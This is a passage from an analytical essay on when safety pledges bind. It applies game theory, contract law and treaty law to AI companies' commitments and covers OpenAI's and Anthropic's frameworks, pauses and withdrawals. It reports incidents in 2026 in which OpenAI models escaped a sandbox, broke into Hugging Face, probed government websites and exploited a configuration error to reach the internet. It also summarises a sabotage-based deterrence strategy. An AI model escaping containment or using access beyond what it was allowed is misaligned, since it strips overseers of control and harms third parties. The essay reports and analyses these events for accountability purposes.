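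Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by letting players make side payments. In one version of Chicken, the players replace the real contest with a symbolic one in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5. A crash then gives each driver a payoff of -2 instead of -9. In randomly generated games, such improvements existed substantially more often when side payments were allowed.

A Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda from April 2026 applies the idea to AI systems. Two AIs could agree to accept the outcome of a simulated war if their bargaining fails. Or an AI could design its successor to care slightly more about some harmless new goal, so that anyone threatening the successor would threaten that goal instead. The agenda also describes several ways in which these plans could fail:

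- An AI that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more, and its rival may foresee this and refuse to take part.
- The two sides may prefer different improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.
- Developers may rule out an improvement by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI ever to change its goals without human approval, if a war might leave nobody to give it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, addresses some of the incentive problems by having programs renegotiate whenever their first choices would clash. According to the agenda, this gives each side a reason to take part, but only under assumptions about what each AI believes and how well it can verify what the other would have done. The loser of a simulated war is also in the same position as the electrician in October. He has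 to hand over what he lost, and without a binding mechanism he could start a real war instead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI strategy that relies on threats. They argue that if a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Other states have reason to act because a state that loses control of such a system endangers everyone, and one that keeps control could dominate the rest. These states could start by spying and covertly tampering with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres.

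Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default situation because sabotage is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. They dismiss voluntary pauses, arguing that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". Rivals only need to recognize their situation, without a long treaty negotiation, but the paper also recommends steps to keep it stable, including making the stages of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

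This threat is more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation because a state has a reason to carry it out when the time comes. Sabotage stops the project that provoked it, whereas retaliating after a nuclear attack achieves nothing. Lewis's paradox therefore doesn't arise. But the target can threaten to treat any attack on its data centres as an act of war, and the two states are then playing Chicken. They may also disagree about which projects are destabilizing, just as Kokotajlo's AIs disagree about which demands are bullying. And since sabotage has to happen before a project succeeds, a state has a reason to strike early if it is unsure how close its rival is.

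Secrecy also makes attacks easier to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues want every side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. But they also recommend cyberattacks that leave few traces, and point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover. If a state mistakes sabotage for a software bug, it doesn't learn that its rival will enforce the limit. It may also blame its rival for a real bug and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

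Inspections would reduce both risks, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. But inspectors learn where the chips and power lines are, which is useful to a saboteur. A state will therefore admit inspectors only if it trusts its rival's promise not to attack a project that passes, and the rival has to keep that promise after it has learned everything it wanted from the inspections.

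## Changed circumstances, mistaken pledges and efficient breach

Few people would hold a state to its promise not to attack a rival's project if the state later learned that the rival had deceived the inspectors. A policy of keeping one's word therefore needs conditions under which a promise stops binding. If the conditions are too strict, people will keep promises that no longer benefit anyone, and if they are too loose, nobody can rely on promises.

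### Commitment and flexibility

Suppose an AI company has to decide how many weeks to test each new model before releasing it. Some models need more testing than others, and the company learns how much only after building the model. By then its managers want to release it, so they choose b weeks fewer than the right number. If the loss is the square of the error, letting them choose freely leads to a loss of b² every time. A rule that always requires the average right number removes their bias but ignores the differences between models, so its average loss is σ², the variance of the right number. Binding the managers to the rule is better only when b² is greater than σ².

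In the table, half the models need 7 weeks and half need 13, so σ² is 9. The managers want to test for 4 weeks less than they should, so b² is 16.

| Arrangement | Weeks of testing if the model needs 7 | Weeks of testing if the model needs 13 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers choose freely | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Always 10 weeks | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| At least 7 weeks | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 7 or 13 weeks, managers decide which | 7 | 7 | 18 |
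| 7 or 13 weeks, an outsider decides which | 7 | 13 | 0 |

The fixed rule beats free choice here, but if the managers' bias were only 2 weeks, free choice would lose 4 and beat the rule. An exception helps a great deal if an outsider decides whether it applies, but if the managers decide, they call every model a 7-week model and the company does worse than with no rule.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003) studies a similar trade-off for a person who wants to save, expects to be tempted to spend, and will learn more about her needs later. In the model, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings, and under some conditions that is the only restriction she needs. The stronger the temptation is compared with how much her needs vary, the less freedom she should leave herself. If outsiders could verify her needs, she could avoid the temptation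 by signing a contract whose terms depend on them.

Smart's charge of rule worship fits people whose b is close to zero, which is rarely true of someone who wants to get out of a promise.

### The value of being trusted

Binding oneself can be worthwhile even without any bias. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a government that has the right goals and knows exactly what its policies will do. It would prefer that nobody build on a certain flood plain, but if people do, its best response is to protect them with dams and levees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living there is worth 10 to the residents, floods would cost them 30, and levees cost 20. Once the houses are there, levees are cheaper than floods, so the government builds them. People foresee this and move in, and the country spends 20 to gain 10. If the government could bind itself never to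 build levees, nobody would move in.

Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled its patent and let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less. In both cases the government loses because other people act now on what they think it will do later. The testing company is in a similar position if customers and regulators treat it better because they expect it to follow its rule. If their trust is worth V, binding the managers is better when b² + V is greater than σ². With σ² at 25 and b² at 16, the company should leave its managers free unless V is more than 9.

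How much of V remains after an exception depends on whether other people would still have relied on the rule if they had known about the exception. Contract law has a very broad exception, because it usually lets people break a contract if they pay for the other party's loss.

### Breaking a contract and paying for it

Suppose a seller promises goods for 100 to a buyer who values them at 120, and then someone else offers 150. If the seller breaks the contract, he must compensate the buyer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, the aim is to leave the buyer as well off as if the seller had performed. The buyer hasn't paid yet, so the seller owes him 20. The seller ends up with 130 instead of 100, the buyer still gains 20, and the goods go to someone who values them at 150 or more. Economists call this an efficient breach.

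In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". He was describing the law as a bad man would see it, who asks only what the courts will do to him. The Foole would see it the same way. Holmes separated law from morals to study the law clearly, so his remark is weak evidence that breaking a contract is morally fine.

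The judge and economist Richard Posner goes further. He treats a contract as an option to perform or pay, so a seller who pays hasn't broken his promise, even if he only wanted the higher price. Posner also explains why courts shouldn't normally order the seller to deliver. If they did, the seller would have to pay the buyer to release him. In the example, he would pay up to 50 and the buyer would accept anything above 20, so they would haggle over the 30 in between. Haggling is costly, and if it fails, the goods may go to the person who values them less.

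The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, objects that the morality of promising is stricter than this. Someone who promises goods has to deliver them unless the other person agrees to take money instead. Money may be an acceptable substitute if delivery has become impossible or very difficult for a good reason, but a better offer isn't such a reason. Shiffrin also rejects the idea that the seller only promised to deliver or pay. A promise to deliver the goods "unless something better comes along" wouldn't be a promise.

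Shiffrin's view allows for conditional promises. Someone who says "I promise to be there if I can" has to turn down later invitations, but may stay at work to meet a deadline she already had. Shiffrin objects that a decent person can't accept a justification for the law that treats broken promises as welcome, though she doesn't claim that the law forces anyone to break one. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a reply to her article, disputes her claim that damages fall short of what promising requires.

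In the example, the goods can go to the higher bidder on either view, but on Shiffrin's view the seller has to ask the buyer first, and the buyer can then demand part of the extra 30. The views therefore differ on who may decide that 20 is enough. This hardly matters to a buyer who only wanted a profit, but it matters a great deal to one who wanted something money can't replace.

### What the parties would have agreed

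Shavell (2009), in *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral*, defends some breaches in another way. Contracts leave out most of what could happen, because discussing every possibility takes time. Suppose a man agrees to clear a woman's driveway whenever it snows, and thieves take his equipment. Shavell thinks he should do what the contract requires if it covers theft, and otherwise what they would have agreed to if they had discussed it.

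Shavell argues that they would have required him to clear the snow only where this cost him less than it was worth to her. Suppose it would cost him $300 and is worth $100 to her. Both would then prefer a contract under which he leaves the snow and pays her $110. The size of the damages therefore affects whether a breach is moral. If he has to pay her the full value of a cleared driveway, he will break the contract only when clearing it would cost him more than that, and in those cases she would have agreed to excuse him. But if a cleared driveway is worth $200 to her and he has to pay only $50, he will break the contract even when clearing it would cost him $120, which she would not have agreed to. Shavell thinks that courts usually award too little, partly because they neglect losses that are hard to measure, and that many actual breaches are therefore morally suspect.

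In an earlier survey, reported in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (2005), Shavell found that people usually called breach unethical when asked about it in general. They tended not to when told that the contract hadn't covered the situation and that both parties knew they wouldn't have required performance if it had.

The seller with the better offer may not benefit from this argument. Shavell restricts it to contracts to make something or provide a service, and notes that people who sell existing property have less reason to agree to exceptions. A buyer who has secured the goods for 100 would rather take them and sell them for 150 himself. In her answer to Shavell, *Could breach of contract be immoral?*, Shiffrin also disputes the general argument. She denies that the parties would always have chosen the terms he describes, and denies that terms they never discussed are a good guide to what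 they owe each other.

### When states can leave a treaty

Treaties can last for decades, so states need a rule for changes they didn't plan for. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state can't invoke a change that its own breach caused. According to the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT)*, a page on withdrawal from an energy treaty, states may invoke the rule only in exceptional circumstances.

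The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros project. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build works on the Danube together for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary later suspended work on its share, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it would end the treaty. Its reasons included political change, the project's falling profitability, and advances in environmental knowledge and law.

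The Court rejected all of these. It held that the politics of the 1970s weren't an essential basis of an agreement about energy and floods, and that lower profits didn't radically transform what the two states had to do. It also held that the environmental developments weren't completely unforeseen, since the treaty contained articles that let the parties adapt the project to them.

Hungary also pleaded necessity. The Court answered that an emergency can excuse a state from its duty, but that the duty revives when the emergency ends. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty by diverting the river in October 1992, but Hungary had already given notice in May, so it couldn't use that breach to justify leaving. The Court held that wrongdoing on both sides hadn't ended the treaty, although the two states could have ended it by agreement.

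### Applying the tests to public safety pledges

A public safety pledge usually has no contract behind it, but it can still be a promise. Shiffrin cites the standard American legal definition of a promise as a communicated intention that justifies others in believing the speaker has committed himself. "We will not release a model that fails this test" meets this definition much more easily than "we aim to test our models thoroughly". American courts enforce only promises that people exchange for something or reasonably rely on to their detriment, but Shiffrin thinks a promise is morally binding even if the promiser got nothing for it.

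A company that breaks such a pledge usually pays nobody. Shavell argues that when a company breaks a contract and pays full damages, this shows that keeping the contract would have cost more than it was worth. If the company pays nothing, the breach shows only that keeping the pledge would have cost it more than the reputation it expected to lose. Defending the breach therefore requires comparing the company's costs directly with the pledge's value to everyone it protected. The company can measure its own costs fairly well, but the public's loss may be a slightly higher chance of a disaster, which is easy to underestimate.

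The company can't easily ask for release either. The carpenter can release the electrician from the wiring, but no single person can release a company from a promise to the public. Its board can't, because that would amount to the company releasing itself. Outsiders' approval of a change is evidence that it is reasonable, but they can't waive other people's claims.

Companies often say they can't keep a pledge because their rivals haven't made a similar one. This excuse fails the first condition of Article 62 if the company was already in a race when it made the pledge. Shavell would accept that people leave some foreseeable events out of contracts, as the man with the snow-clearing equipment left out theft, but they do so because those events are too unlikely to be worth discussing. Continued competition from rivals is the most likely difficulty for a pledge of restraint. Such a pledge would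 be easy to keep if everyone else held back too, so its main value is in committing the company to hold back when they don't.

Posner's view is no more lenient. He sees a contract as partly a form of insurance, and quotes Holmes on a man who promises that it will rain tomorrow. The man can't control the weather, but he has taken on the risk of a dry day. Similarly, a company that makes an unconditional pledge of restraint has taken on the risk that its rivals will carry on. It could have made the pledge conditional on their restraint. Even then, the Danube judgment suggests that it should wait for them to break their side before leaving, even if it expects them to.

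The company has a better argument if keeping the pledge would hurt the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a careful developer thinks that if it stops, a careless one will take the lead and make a disaster more likely. If it is right, the public would want it to continue, and by Shavell's test they would have agreed to the exception. But the company profits from believing this argument, so b is likely to be large. Like the managers who call every model a 7-week model, the company would probably find that the exception always applied, so it should have to convince someone who gains nothing from the conclusion.

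Pledges can also be mistaken from the start. Suppose a company promises to run a safety test, and researchers then discover that the test doesn't detect the danger. Running it would help nobody, and the people who relied on the pledge would want a better test. The company should switch to one and explain why. The same reasoning doesn't apply if the test works but costs ten times what the company expected, because the company misjudged its own costs and the people who relied on the pledge had no part in that mistake.

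### Escape clauses, renegotiation and unilateral revision

With an escape clause, people know about an exception before they rely on a pledge, so they can decide how much to rely on it, and a company that uses the clause hasn't broken its word. The clause makes the pledge look weaker, but if the company would in fact have used the exception, the stronger pledge would have misled people. The best clauses name events that outsiders can check and let an outsider decide whether they have happened, as in "unless a named evaluator finds that a rival has released an equally dangerous model." A clause like "unless circumstances make this unwise" leaves the company as free as if it had made no pledge.

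No clause covers everything, so a company also needs a way to change a pledge openly. It can publish the change it wants and its evidence, invite objections, and keep to the old terms until it has answered them. This is slow, but the Danube judgment supports taking the time. The Court didn't set a standard notice period for leaving a treaty, and held that the parties should settle the period by consulting in good faith. If an emergency leaves no time for this, the company can suspend the pledge and say what would bring it back into force. The Court likewise treated necessity as an excuse that lasts only as long as the emergency.

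A company that revises a pledge on its own authority can act quickly, and it may know facts that it can't safely publish. But if it can change any term at any time for any reason, its pledge is only a report of its current plans. Other people will learn to treat its pledges that way, and V will fall even for the ones it means to keep. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in 2026 made these distinctions important in practice, but they apply to every developer that asks others to trust a pledge.

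### What a company owes people who relied on its pledge

The fairest test of a new exception is whether the people who relied on the pledge would still have done so if the company had stated the exception at the start. Suppose an engineer took a job that paid $50,000 a year less than another offer because the company had pledged to stop if its models became too dangerous, and she valued that pledge at $80,000 a year. If the company had added "unless our rivals carry on", and she had thought there was a 70% chance that they would, the pledge would have been worth only $24,000 to her and she would have taken the other job. At a 20% chance, it would have been worth $64,000 and she would still have joined. An exception can therefore pass the test if people would have thought it unlikely to apply when they relied on the pledge.

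If the exception fails, the company owes something to the people who relied on the pledge. The engineer expected a company that would stop when it should, and money can't give her that. The company could instead put her where she would have been without the pledge. If it withdraws the pledge after three years, she will have given up $150,000 in pay because she relied on it. Few companies will pay that, but they can at least tell her early that they are withdrawing the pledge and let her leave without penalty.

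Notice matters more than compensation to legislators who relied on a pledge. Suppose a parliament put off a law on testing because the main developers had pledged to do the testing, and passing the law would take two years. If a developer withdraws its pledge without notice, the public has neither the pledge nor the law for two years. The developer should give others enough notice to replace the protection it is removing, or keep to the old terms until they have.

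If the company is breaking its word, it should also admit that. Calling a withdrawal an update or a clarification makes it harder for people to see that they have lost something and need to act. Shiffrin doubts that a promiser can exempt himself in advance from blame for a breach. The people he let down can forgive him, but only if they recognize that he wronged them.

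## What AI developers have pledged and what they have done

To hold a company to its word, people need to know what it promised and what it did, and both were often unclear with the earliest AI safety pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting on their abilities and labelling AI-generated content.

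### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54%, or 52% in another version of the paper. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, so the other ten averaged less than 50%.

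The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that someone would have to steal to copy it. They had committed to "investing in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which a company could arguably do by buying almost any security software. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so publicly scores zero, the same as a company that does nothing. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted vague wording, since Wang and colleagues found that it was often unclear what a commitment required. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. OpenAI, for example, published a report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports. Wang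 and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out.

### Seoul and the published frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. According to DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024), the companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model at all" if they couldn't manage severe risks. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The signatories set their own risk thresholds, so a company that sets none can't be shown to have exceeded one.

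The evaluation nonprofit METR compares the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In 2025 it found that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, even though outsiders can easily check this. Many of the published frameworks contain if-then commitments, including conditions for halting development.

Developers did less to keep an earlier promise of access to models. Four of them agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

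Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental. It published a six-page safety document about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which call for public transparency about safety work. Google replied that it was meeting them.

The White House commitments were more specific, calling for reports on "all new significant model public releases", but set no deadline. If an experimental version that anyone can use counts as a public release, people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks without the report Google had promised. Otherwise, Google was on time. Either way, a safety report is most useful to people before they start relying on the model.

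### Computing power and the promise to stop competing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The pledge was specific and would have been expensive to keep. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

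OpenAI's 20% pledge was less generous than it sounded because it covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that computing power later grew tenfold, keeping the pledge in full would have taken 2% of the new total. OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule and published no record of how much computing power it had provided. The public learned of the shortfall only because people close to the team talked about it, at a time when the company's exit agreements discouraged criticism.

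OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, contains a pledge that would require a much larger sacrifice. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI promises to cooperate when it would gain the most by defecting. But OpenAI judges whether a rival is close and whether it is safety-conscious enough, and it can always find some fault with a rival's values. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both still developing more capable models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

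### An escape clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model High if it would make existing routes to such harm much easier, and Critical if it would open up new ones. It promises not to release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even while developing it.

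The framework also has an escape clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, but only if

- it judges that this does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

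OpenAI wrote this exception before anyone needed it and can use it only after a rival has acted, as the Danube judgment would suggest. Anyone who relied on the pledge could have read the clause first. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the conditions are met, with oversight by a committee of its board. The last condition also requires little when the rival is careless, since OpenAI could do more than a rival that does almost nothing and still do very little.

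The remaining protection is the judgment about overall risk, which is flawed when several companies reason in the same way. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points, which each can describe as too small to matter. Together they add one percentage point, as much as the total risk before the careless release.

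OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its internal safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and none of the three conditions applies to that decision.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity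 it monitored.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model, and that it was pausing any work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave Astra the Critical rating and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release.

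The next pause was broader. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and hours later it announced that it had stopped training its latest models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained the pause differently. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

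OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the August measures as what the company had "always said" it would do, but the framework only partly supports this.

| What OpenAI stopped | What its framework required |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in | A review of the safeguards, if they weren't working as expected |
| Astra work that missed the new controls, and the largest run until 28 August | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI had specified them |
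| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A review of the safeguards |

For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, that pledge could have required almost no delay, because the company could write the standard and resume work the same day. OpenAI went further by holding work back until that work met the new controls, although some Astra training that already met them continued. The framework didn't call for a pause in the other two cases. The Seoul pledge might have, but only if OpenAI had concluded that it couldn't manage the risks.

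The framework was also out of date when OpenAI needed it. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but the update was unfinished when Astra reached that level.

These pauses are better evidence of good faith than a published document, because they delayed valuable work. But OpenAI had other reasons to pause. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and several senior safety staff had already left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). An opportunistic company might well have paused under the same pressure, so a pause that nobody was demanding would be much stronger evidence of good faith.

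### Which pledges the companies kept

The companies have the best record on pledges that required few resources and that anyone could check, such as publishing a framework, though even that record is incomplete. They have done worst on pledges that required many resources and that only insiders could check. The promise of computing power was more specific than most, but outsiders couldn't check it without access to the accounts. When a pledge is vague, a company can fall well short of what people expected without clearly breaking it.

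Few pledges were specific, costly and easy to check all at once, so the record can't show whether companies would generally keep pledges of that kind. The closest example is the rule on Critical models, which OpenAI followed, but its literal terms required little. Most of the costly restraint in 2026 came from decisions OpenAI made at the time rather than from earlier pledges, so the company could also end a pause at its own discretion. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) as an aspiration.

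Independent graders also find that AI companies' plans fall short of their promises. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D each. In the category for preventing catastrophic loss of control, no company scored above a D. The grades combine policies, disclosures and research, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a better policy before testing whether it would follow that policy.

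### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 makes some of these pledges enforceable. JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists its main duties, most of which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

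Within weeks, in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal use. But in describing the danger, the framework refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both abilities, and that it was complying with the law. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. Before SB 53, such a dispute would at most have embarrassed OpenAI.

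SB 53 lets each developer decide what goes in its framework. It doesn't set the level of risk at which a company must stop, or require a company to promise that it will ever stop. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An engineer who took a job because of a pledge might therefore learn of the change a month after it happened.

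New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to assess and reduce systemic risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable. This makes something like the Seoul pledge a duty, but each company proposes its own test of acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the code, though the law still applies to the company.

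Legal duties may also lead companies to separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If a promise to halt appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California may find it harder to enforce under SB 53.

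Companies can be sued over what they say about their safety work. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that summer's incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), and of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

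## Anthropic's pause commitment and its withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised more in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever it was building models faster than it could carry out the safety procedures for them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

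### The original policy and its exceptions

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, and later joined Anthropic, where he worked on the 2026 rewrite. A company would name dangerous abilities in advance and the safeguards each would require. METR foresaw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep scaling if its rivals did. The company would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

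Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and defined the third, ASL-3, in detail. ASL-3 mainly guards against theft of the model and against people with modest resources using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. The pledge was therefore vague about the later period, when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice.

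Anthropic could revise the policy, and its published version history lists four versions before the rewrite (Anthropic 2026). Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

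The company also admitted small lapses. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets out two lists of safeguards for each dangerous ability. Anthropic plans to put the first list in place whatever other companies do. The second list contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

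The two lists differ most on AI that could automate the work of top research teams. The recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish what it finds. The old policy would have required Anthropic to put adequate safeguards in place before continuing.

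Two new kinds of document replace the old requirement. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must both approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals are already creating.

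An appendix to the policy still contains three commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
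| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until it matches those competitors' safety |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic published three more versions by the end of May, none of which restored the old pledge. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

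### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

The company's main argument is that pausing alone would increase total risk. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argues similarly that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% when somebody else does.

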